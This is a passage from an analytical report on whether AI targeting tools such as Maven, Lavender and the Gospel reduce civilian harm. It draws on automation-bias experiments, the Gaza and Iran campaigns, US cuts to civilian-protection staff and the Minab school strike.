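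In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per cent. These figures understate people's tendency to follow wrong advice, because they are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent or so of the easier rounds, and the survey group in about 18 per cent.

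The cadets were better at recognising aircraft to begin with, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the young people in the public sample barely responded. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they can't be sure because three years separate the two surveys and people who choose West Point may differ from others before they arrive.

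They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. That interpretation is probably too strong. They counted every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection, and the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that they included people who had no reason to change because their first answer was already right. They also say that the measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

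A gap in the experiment's design matters more for warning software. The experiment measured how people respond to bad advice from a machine, but not how they respond when it fails to give a needed warning. In the invented safety-net example, misplaced trust in the absence of a warning could cancel the benefit.

Working with an assistant for longer doesn't seem to make people immune to its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped to gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which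 meant sacrificing the civilians, and then recommended the opposite.

After the first recommendation, about half the cadets in each group changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and about half of the 30 ended with their original choice. The dilemma has no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence and not error. Everyone also received the advice in the same order, so it is hard to tell whether the plea for civilians persuaded the cadets or they were drifting back to their original choice.

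The result for the human assistant in this experiment gives some reason to doubt that machines have a special influence over people. Horowitz and Kahn similarly found that a human analyst described as well tested changed more minds than an AI described in the same words. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary tendency to listen to advice. An army can't avoid that tendency by removing the software, because the officer would then be listening to an analyst. But unlike an analyst, one flawed program can give the same bad advice in every headquarters at once.

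All of these experiments leave out the pressure of a real command. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations of the models themselves for showing little about how people use them in a hierarchy with only minutes to decide, or how operators' skills decline over time. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could direct staff to trust an algorithm more than is warranted. The headquarters would then make the error even if every operator reasoned well. The University of New South Wales experiment with Athena, which found no significant effect in simple scenes, has the same limits.

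### What is known from actual wars

So far, the evidence from wars consists of individual cases, not error rates. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The system's automatic tracking and friend-or-foe identification had failed, and the units normally left the automatic settings on. Since both the technology and the organisation failed, it is not clear that better sensors or more sceptical crews alone would be enough to prevent such accidents.

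Researchers disagree even about the single case of the *Vincennes*. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, so they cite the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine. Crootof says the system showed a fighter's icon, and draws the opposite lesson. They can't both be right about what identification the system displayed, and a case that supports opposite lessons shouldn't carry much weight in an argument about AI.

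Neither advocates nor critics offer evidence that compares civilian harm with and without an AI tool. Bornstein's account of Athena in the Australian test comes closest, but it describes an exercise and contains no figures. Outsiders can't get basic performance data for the systems now used in war. When Jon Bateman interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, he introduced the conversation by asking whether the main systems work at all and added that the government "won't tell you".

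Manson reported that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them (GZERO Media, 2026). In Manson's account, commanders still make the final decision but are losing the ability to verify what reaches them. This is plausible, because if the same number of reviewers look at every target, each target gets a fifth of the time. The software would then have to become much more accurate just to make up for the lost checking.

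Assaad and Dorsey see a gap between what proponents claim and what has happened in practice. They consider the claims reasonable if armies develop these systems with the same discipline as other equipment whose failure can kill, but they argue that developers have instead cut short the usual testing to field the software quickly. They also point out that a system's use can change after testing. Operators adapted Maven from video analysis to targeting, so a legal review of the original use would not have covered the new one.

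Assaad and Dorsey's evidence for the harm itself is weaker and consists mostly of reporting from Gaza. This reporting suggests that systems built to produce many targets contributed to more civilian deaths, partly because the systems were inaccurate, but it is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, for example, think early accounts that Israeli operators had only seconds to review a target were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. Assaad and Dorsey also write that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes with proper constraints.

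Defenders of the software reply that critics compare it with a perfect system, when the alternative is a tired person looking at a poor picture. In the incidents CNA studied, people made the mistakes without AI. A post published by the ICRC (2026) applies a similarly modest standard to models that forecast the effects of damage to infrastructure. Energy planners use such models to narrow the range of possibilities and find weak points, without expecting perfect data. A military could use one to work out which hospitals and water pumps would lose power if it bombed an electrical substation.

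The reply is right that a tool that makes mistakes can still save lives if people make more mistakes without it. But it assumes that they do, which has to be shown by comparison, and in the best-known comparison, on tanks, the soldiers did better than the tool. Those soldiers may have been fresh, and someone in the fourteenth hour of a shift might score well below 84 per cent, but nobody has published that number either. Since armies say they will use both people and machines, the comparison should be between a crew with the tool and an equally tired crew without it.

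A study could start by comparing units that get the tool at different times. It would need a record of every strike, including those that harmed nobody and those called off because of a warning, and a log of what the software displayed and what the crew did next. Somebody outside the unit would have to establish who was hurt, by visiting the site or talking to residents where possible. The researchers would have to report misidentification and collateral damage separately, and give the number of strikes as well as the share that went wrong.

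The study would also have to be large. If 5 per cent of strikes harmed civilians without the tool and 4 per cent with it, researchers would need about 6,700 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total, about 13,400, is roughly the number of targets US forces hit in 38 days in Iran. If the tool halved the rate, about 900 strikes in each group would be enough. Both figures are minimums, because strikes by the same unit tend to be similar and so provide less information than independent ones.

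Armies could learn something sooner by running the software on recordings of past strikes, both those that harmed civilians and those that didn't, and counting the mistakes it would have caught and the false alarms it would have raised. Crews in a simulator could then work through the same recordings with and without the warnings, late in a shift and with a superior asking for a decision. This would put no civilian at risk, and the US military already has the recordings from many of the incidents that CNA studied.

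## Do fewer errors per strike mean fewer civilians harmed?

Even if software makes each strike safer for civilians, a force that strikes more often because of it may harm more of them. The total depends on three numbers:

Civilians harmed = number of strikes × civilian harm rate × average number harmed in each harmful strike

In a hypothetical example, a force carries out 100 strikes, 10 per cent of them harm civilians, and each harmful strike harms 4 people, for a total of 100 × 0.10 × 4 = 40. The force then buys software that halves the harm rate to 5 per cent, and it uses the time saved to triple its strikes. The number of civilians harmed rises by 50 per cent, to 300 × 0.05 × 4 = 60, even though each strike is half as likely to harm civilians.

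If the average number of civilians harmed per harmful strike stays the same, a force that multiplies its harm rate by *m* can multiply its number of strikes by up to 1/*m* without increasing the total number of civilians harmed.

| Fall in the civilian harm rate | Growth in strikes that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times as many |
| 80% | 5 times as many |
| 90% | 10 times as many |

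Heavier bombs or more crowded targets can also cancel the gain, even if the number of strikes stays the same. If each harmful strike harms 8 people instead of 4, the force with the better software is back to harming 100 × 0.05 × 8 = 40 people.

Errors cause only some of the harm to civilians, because an attacker can identify a fighter correctly and knowingly kill the fighter's family. Suppose a force bombs 100 men in their homes, 10 of them wrongly identified as fighters, and each home holds 5 civilians besides the target. If the strikes kill everyone in the homes, 510 civilians die. If perfect software removes the 10 mistaken targets and the force does not replace them, 450 civilians die, about 12 per cent fewer. If the force bombs 10 real fighters at home instead, 500 die, about 2 per cent fewer.

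### Where the saved time goes

A force can strike only as often as its scarcest resource allows, whether that is targets, staff to check them, aircraft, bombs or permission. Targeting software mostly relieves shortages of targets and staff. If every aircraft is already busy, staff might spend the time they save on better checks, but if aircraft are waiting for something to hit, commanders will probably want more targets.

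Israel's air force often had to wait for new targets. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine, for *‘A mass assassination factory’*, that in the Gaza wars of 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets with military value after attacking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks or less. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI system produced 100 a day in 2021. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, called people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets in a book he wrote.

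The British army has presented its prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in similar terms. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the system is supposed to double the army's lethality by cutting the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. These are promises of more strikes, and an army that buys a system to strike more is unlikely to use the time it saves to check targets again.

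### The Israeli systems

On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign in which intelligence staff used several automated tools.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as possible targets, while Lavender suggests people. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), said that Lavender compared almost everyone in Gaza with known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a person marked as a target entered the family home.

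These officers said that staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90 per cent correct. The army then allowed officers to act on its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, just to confirm that the target was a man. The system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

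The 90 per cent figure may not hold for the whole list, because the score that made someone a target kept changing. On days when too few people scored high enough, one officer said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people whom the system considers less likely to be militants, so the share of mistakes would normally rise. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people listed had been correctly identified, about 33,300 would have been militants. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives lower pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad's members may account for the difference, but we can't tell from a sample taken at one threshold.

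The training data may also have been lopsided. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a closely related tool, learned from data on people the military already suspected of links to armed groups and on a large unlabelled population. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports a similar gap in an Israeli targeting system used in 2021. The military had not kept data on the targets its analysts rejected, so the system had few examples of what was not a target.

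The Israeli military rejects much of this account. Its statement, IDF (2024, updated October 2026), describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for analysts to research, and Lavender as a database that connects existing intelligence about militants. Under the rules it describes, neither may be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. The military adds that the tools make errors less likely, but it gives no error rates.

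The best evidence on what happened in practice is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that checks on targets varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

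These accounts are consistent if the rules required independent checks and some units skipped them under pressure. That would also reconcile the report of the 20-second check with the doubts Kahn and colleagues raised about it. The Guardian's article adds little independent confirmation because it draws on the same six officers as +972 Magazine.

### Counting people who have fled

Israeli officers also needed to know how many civilians remained near a target. They divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used mobile phone signals to estimate the share of residents who had left each one. They usually estimated the number of people in a building by taking its pre-war population and assuming that its residents had fled at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood.

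The method can fail badly when people shelter together. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family lived in a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. If we assume that 80 per cent of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would put about 3 people in the house. Kingsley reports that the area was largely empty and that the formula would have suggested only a handful of people. When Israel struck on 16 November 2023, 52 people were inside, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel.

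Phone data was unreliable in other ways too. Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, so many people couldn't charge their phones, and reception had failed across Gaza hours before the strike on the Malaka house. Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. Its population figures for the 620 blocks matched a ten-year-old census. The estimates could also be out of date by the time of a strike. One strike on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad came seven hours after the last check. The man had left, and the bomb killed two women.

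Senior American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023. The model was crude, and a better one might have saved the Malaka family, since a correct figure of 52 would have exceeded even the loosened limit for an ordinary strike. This case supports the argument for better software, but a more accurate figure would help only if the commander's orders made the decision depend on it.

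### What the orders changed

Those orders changed within hours of the Hamas attack. In earlier Gaza wars, Israeli officers could often approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, though sometimes they could risk five and, rarely, ten or more. From 1 p.m. on 7 October, mid-ranking officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike and could pursue even the lowest-ranking fighters, including at home. Warning shots on roofs became optional and rare. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 per cent of the munitions dropped in the first two weeks.

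None of these decisions required AI, and each raises one of the numbers in the formula. Allowing attacks on junior fighters increases the number of strikes. Attacking them at home increases the share of strikes that harm civilians. A higher limit and heavier bombs increase the number of civilians harmed in each of those strikes.

Comparing the pace with earlier wars also helps to separate the effect of the orders from that of the software. The target figures come from +972 Magazine, which took some of them from the military.

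| War in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The military says it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021, yet the pace that year was no higher than before. The pace roughly tripled in 2023, but the orders had also changed by then. The 2021 version may have been weaker, though. Press reports cited by OPB credited that year's AI with only about 200 targets in the whole conflict, far fewer than Kochavi's figure of 100 a day would imply.

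The limit on civilian deaths also changed during the war, while the officers kept the same tools. One officer told +972 Magazine that the limit for a junior militant began at 15, dropped to 5 after a week, and then rose again. The lower limit "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was in it. By this officer's account, lowering the limit stopped strikes that the software had made possible.

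The army also approved Lavender's lists too late for them to explain the first deaths. By about the time the officers say it did so, the dead in Gaza already included 1,903 children and around 1,000 women. Half the targets in the first five days were what the military called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Sources said the military bombed these largely to put pressure on Hamas through civilians, while the military says all of them had a legitimate military purpose. The officers disagree about Lavender's role over time, however, and one said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two.

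Later, the bombing slowed as the military tightened its limits and began saving ammunition. The military used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters, recorded more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months, or about 7,500 a month, and over 30,000 in the year or so that followed, or about 2,400 a month. The military still had its software during the slower period. But most people had fled their homes by then, which made the lists of home addresses less useful, so the new orders don't explain the whole drop in deaths.

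The software probably did help the air force sustain its early pace. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its vetted list within days. Checking tens of thousands of junior fighters by the old method would have taken far longer. Without automation, an order to attack all of them would therefore have had little effect, or the air force would have bombed with less information about who was where. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly argues that AI sped up existing failures but did not cause them.

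The Jerusalem Post reported that the Israeli military had told The Washington Post its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". In the same report, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argued that faster targeting and doubts about accuracy had led to a higher death toll. Both could be partly right, because a tool can lower the harm in a given strike and still help an army carry out so many strikes that total harm rises. Israel has not published the figures that would show whether harm per strike fell.

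### Comparing Gaza with other campaigns

Airwars is a London group that records civilian deaths from air strikes and other attacks. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* found that at least 5,139 civilians were killed in the first 25 days of the Gaza war, according to Countercurrents' *IDF Gaza Bombing ‘By Far the Most Intense, Destructive, and Fatal’ Airwars* (2024). They were killed in more than 600 incidents, according to The New Arab's *First month of Gaza war 'most destructive' for civilians this century*, an average of about eight deaths per incident. The toll was nearly four times that of the deadliest month Airwars had previously recorded, March 2017, during the battle for Mosul, Iraq.

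Yet the average harmful strike killed around twice as many people in Aleppo, Syria, in September 2016 as in Gaza in 2023, according to an analysis by the charity Action on Armed Violence, published on ReliefWeb. Gaza's monthly toll could still be far higher than Aleppo's because so many more strikes in Gaza killed people. The average harmful strike in Gaza also killed more people than in earlier wars there, and the charity suggested larger bombs as one possible reason.

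Neither comparison gives the civilian harm rate. Airwars counts incidents in which someone reported harm, and the number of strikes that harmed nobody is unknown. Reporting also differs between wars. Families in Gaza could often name their dead, while deaths in territory held by Islamic State were harder to document.

### The campaign in Iran

The American campaign against Iran moved at a comparable speed. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The White House gave a total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Dorsey and Moffett wrote in the Lieber Institute article that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour, but this is probably a mistake for the daily figure, since at that rate it would have generated 13,000 targets in about 13 hours.

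The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) quotes the head of Central Command, who in May gave a figure of 13,629 munitions and knew of only one active investigation into civilian casualties. One strike can use several munitions. Israel dropped about 6,000 bombs on 2,687 targets in its first five days in Gaza, more than two per target. In Iran, the official totals for munitions and targets imply barely more than one munition per target, which suggests that they may count different things, and neither is a safe figure for the number of strikes.

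With that warning, the figures can be roughly compared. Dorsey and Moffett cite reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran, or about 13 for every 100 American targets. If Israel attacked 429 targets a day, it attacked about 10,700 in the 25 days that Airwars examined, which gives about 48 civilian deaths per 100 targets. Even if all 3,375 deaths that the World Health Organization recorded in Iran were civilian, the rate there would be only 26 per 100 targets.

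Israel also bombed Iran, so American strikes did not cause all of these deaths, but counting unreported deaths would raise the figure. The two wars differed in their targets. The White House list for Iran includes more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, while in Gaza more than nine in ten of the women and children whose deaths Airwars recorded died in residential buildings. Both armies used AI and attacked at similar speeds, yet they seem to have killed very different numbers of civilians per target. Differences in where and whom they attacked are a more likely explanation than the quality of their software.

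An average also doesn't show when one strike caused much of the harm. The strike on the school in Minab killed more than 150 people. If the count of 1,700 includes all of them, one mistake among 13,000 targets caused about a tenth of the reported civilian deaths. A force could halve its harm rate by avoiding many small mistakes, then lose the whole gain by making one large mistake.

Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran. It's unclear how many of them American strikes caused, but every 100 that they did would add about 0.8 percentage points to the harm rate per target. An earlier American campaign, against the Houthis in Yemen in 2025, reportedly killed at least 224 civilians in 52 days, about as many as US attacks there had killed in the previous 23 years. Without a count of strikes, we can't tell whether each strike became more dangerous or there were simply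 many more of them.

### Whether a faster war is a shorter one

The formula covers only harm from strikes, so defenders of speed can accept it and still argue that a fast campaign saves lives overall. According to Klare, American officials valued Maven because it let them disable Iran's forces quickly and keep those forces from rebuilding. Destroying a launcher early prevents it from firing on a city later, and a shorter war means fewer days of ground fighting, hunger and closed hospitals.

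How much shorter the war must be depends on how many civilians die from its other effects. Suppose a slow campaign makes 100 strikes a day for 60 days and kills one civilian for every five strikes, while other effects of the war kill 20 civilians a day. The strikes kill 1,200 civilians and the other effects kill another 1,200. A fast campaign with the same death rate per strike makes 300 strikes a day but ends in 30 days. Its strikes kill 1,800 civilians and the other effects kill 600, so both campaigns end with 2,400 dead. In this example, a war fought at three times the pace would have to last less than half as long for fewer civilians to die. If nobody died from other effects, it would have to last less than a third as long.

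Recent wars give this argument little support. Israel attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in 35 days, and the war was still going more than a year later. In Iran, a ceasefire followed the intense bombing but collapsed in July 2026. Bombing alone might never have achieved the political aims of either war, however fast it was. But two cases can't refute the argument, because nobody knows how long slower campaigns would have lasted or how many people they would have killed.

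Another defence is that precise, well-informed strikes replace cruder ones. An army that can't locate a rocket launcher might shell the whole district around it, so software that found the launcher would spare people living nearby. In Gaza, the pace of the bombing made some strikes less precise. Two officers told Kingsley that by November 2023 the air force had dropped so many one-ton bombs that it was running short of guidance kits, so pilots had to use unguided bombs. Officers also told +972 Magazine that they used unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were too expensive to waste on them. The military replied that its pilots use unguided bombs with "a high level of precision".

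Speed also matters legally, because which precautions count as feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that creates its own time pressure by choosing to attack at machine speed can't use that pressure to excuse skipped checks. The argument is strongest for fixed buildings, which will still be there tomorrow, and weaker for a mobile launcher about to fire, because the enemy sets the deadline.

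To find out whether a tool reduced harm overall, researchers could start with the same kind of strike records used to study targeting errors. The records would also have to show whether a person or the software first proposed each target, how long staff spent checking it, and how many civilian deaths the orders allowed that day. Researchers could then compare strikes before and after a change in either the software or the limit on civilian deaths, while the other stayed the same. They would also need to know which targets the force would have attacked without the tool, perhaps from plans drawn up before the force began using it.

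The claim about shorter wars needs different evidence. Before a campaign, planners could write down how long they expect it to last at two or three different speeds, and how many civilians they expect to die in each case from bombing and everything else. Few of these forecasts would be exact, but a government that made none would have little basis for saying afterwards that speed had saved lives. For Gaza, part of the record may never exist. Eleven officers told Kingsley that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

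## What happened when the United States cut its civilian protection staff but kept the software

In 2022 the United States began to build the staff and database it would need to learn from civilian deaths. It dismantled most of this in 2025, while its forces were rapidly adopting Maven, and in February 2026 it went to war with Iran. Because the military kept the software but dropped much of the reform, these two years are an unplanned test, and the hardest so far, of the claim that AI helps civilians only as part of a wider reform.

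### How the programme shrank

At the programme's height, the Pentagon had around 200 people working on civilian harm, according to ProPublica. Former staff said in March 2026 that about 90 per cent of the programme had gone. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the central office created under the 2022 plan, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unpublished annual report by the Center that The Intercept cited. The civilian harm team at US Central Command, which ran the war on Iran, shrank from ten people to one, according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper. ProPublica's sources said the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, so it is unclear how many people there were working on civilian harm when the bombing began.

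The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, checked all 133 actions in the plan and reported in May 2026. In February 2025 the inspectors had judged most of the 11 objectives largely complete. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, the department had fully met none of them.

No single order ended the programme. In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed closing the Center or cutting it sharply, and in May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center to exist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had still announced no decision in April 2026, but the department's commands and offices acted as if he had. The steering committee of senior officials did not meet after December 2024, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for the civilian harm database and for the instructors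 who trained red teams. One command official told the inspectors that the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

The database was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. Testers had found it unusable, with serious data-handling problems, so the Army gave up a tool that did not yet work. But the inspectors describe no replacement, and the Center had been counting on the database for three of its nine purposes under the law.

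The reform had also been slow before the cuts. The steering committee took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and only three of ten commands could show that their war plans even partly covered civilian life. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set goals and measures to find out whether the plan was working, but the department refused. As a result, nobody can say how many civilians the programme was protecting when it shrank, which weakens any comparison of the years before and after.

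### The administration's reasons

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered the inspectors in December 2025. He thought it prudent for the Center and the department's policy to "reflect the current leadership's priorities and direction", and argued that the department was obeying the law because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspectors replied that the law lists tasks as well as an office. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officers, also said that the department already complied with federal law. It attributed the end of the Army's red-team training to "funding constraints" and said that it and the Center had begun working with a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany to explore ways to provide such training to the commands.

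Neither answer included evidence that the work had failed to protect civilians or hindered operations. Hegseth has been clearer in public about the priorities Colby mentioned, putting "lethality" first and describing military lawyers as "roadblocks". Opponents of the programme had a more substantial argument. According to ProPublica, they said that the laws of war and ordinary targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who have to adapt quickly.

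Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that the cuts made failed strikes more likely, and that misidentification wastes munitions and staff time. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote during his confirmation that commanders "see positive impacts from the program". An army can still have too many reviewers. These are opinions too, and some of the officials may have been defending their own posts, but the opinions come from the people whom the extra oversight was supposed to be holding back.

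The administration also denied that it had stopped caring about mistakes. "Where things happen that need to be investigated, we will investigate," Hegseth said in March 2026, according to The Daily Beast. Two months later, Cooper knew of only one active casualty investigation from the campaign, and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

That number is a poor measure of how many civilians the campaign harmed. A command with one person working on civilian harm will open few investigations, however many people its strikes kill. Other commands had the same difficulty. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send its evidence of civilian deaths to US Southern Command, but the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center, which by then had nine people.

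### What the Pentagon built meanwhile

The Center worked on two AI tools as it shrank. One, inside Maven, is meant to give commands in the field a fuller picture of the civilians around them. A current defence official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". The other is a prototype assistant that adds the Center's material on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already uses, so that staff can quickly analyse civilian life in an area during operations. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent, and several more units have asked for it.

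If an assessment used to take 100 hours, it would now take three, so one analyst could produce about 33 times as many. At that rate, nine people with the assistant could produce more than seven times as many assessments as 40 people without it, which makes the cuts look almost harmless.

But the figure measures only how long an assessment takes, not whether it includes every clinic and school, whether anyone checked it, or whether a commander changed a strike after reading it. Suppose the records still list a school as a naval building. An analyst with 100 hours might look at a recent photograph or call somebody who knows the town. The assistant could repeat the mistake in three hours, and this would still count as a 97 per cent reduction in time.

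Saved time can help civilians if staff use it to check more sites, or if they finish assessments early enough to affect the decision to strike. Earlier assessments are the best argument for the assistant. If a target turns up in the morning and a commander wants to hit it by evening, an assessment that takes four days will come too late, but one that takes three hours might change the decision.

An exercise would be a good way to test this, because its designers know where they have placed schools and other protected sites. They could give the same district to teams with and without the assistant, then count the protected sites each team missed and the strikes each team changed. The official's remark about a better layer of protection may well be right, but it is one person's judgement, and nobody has published results from such a test.

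The assistant and the Maven tool also need somebody to keep supplying records of where and why civilians are harmed, which the abandoned database was meant to provide. Maven itself has a more secure future because, according to Hudson, the Pentagon made it a formal "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure long-term funding.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school is next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was once part of the same compound. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base that day. As Just Security notes, the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible.

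The school had been visible for years. The dates below come mostly from satellite images described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
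|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base share a compound; public maps already mark a school | The target database lists the building as part of the base |
| 2015–16 | A fence and separate entrances appear | No update |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible | No update |
| 2019 | The building is in use as a school | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from the buildings around it | No update |
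| February 2026 | Children are at the school | The school is on a list of verified targets |

The last entry comes from a letter to Hegseth in which Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, blames outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

The analyst's note from 2019 never reached the commanders. The central target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note without correcting the entry.

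The *New York Times* reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and play area were already there, and its age alone can't explain the mistake. A reviewer could have seen the changes by comparing it with earlier images, but Albergotti points out that one who didn't would have had little reason to doubt the label.

American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, in which specialists check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined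 as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 hardly anyone was available to fill the jobs. Part of the problem therefore began long before the 2025 cuts.

Counts of the dead differ by source. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults. In a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released in July, senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That total is lower than the Iranian count of children alone. Press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry give 123 children. The reports agree that most of the dead were children and that more than 150 people died.

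### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In early July 2026, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was years out of date. Three sources said that senior officials went ahead without having it rechecked, for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Analysts had been unable to update everything before the attack began. The New Arab's account does not name the platform, so it may or may not have been Maven.

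This report most undermines the expectation that warning software will work by itself, because the software did warn. But the warning seems to have been general. If hundreds of the first day's targets carried the same message about old intelligence, a commander would have learned that the list was unreliable, but not which building was a school. A warning that appears on most targets is easy to dismiss, for the same reason that officers start to ignore a machine with many false alarms. A specific warning, such as "A public map shows a school at this address", would have been harder to dismiss.

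Commanders could also have responded to the general warning by delaying strikes on the flagged buildings. The buildings would still have been there later, although hitting a base before its crews can disperse has some military value, and the first day of a war is the best chance to do it. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders put that advantage, or simply the pressure to produce targets, ahead of another check.

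The military's handling of the mistake also made it harder to learn from. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a later CNN report by Cohen, says analysts finished the first two stages of the damage review within a week and concluded that the United States had hit the school. In a third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally studies all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered that stage by early July. One US official told CNN that a separate investigation had taken its place. An officer from outside Central Command delivered that investigation's findings in April, and the command kept them. Only a handful of officers could read the interviews, although American forces were still bombing Iran and might have used the interviews to avoid a similar mistake.

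The official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and needed further study. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran for the strike, later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

### What is known about AI's part

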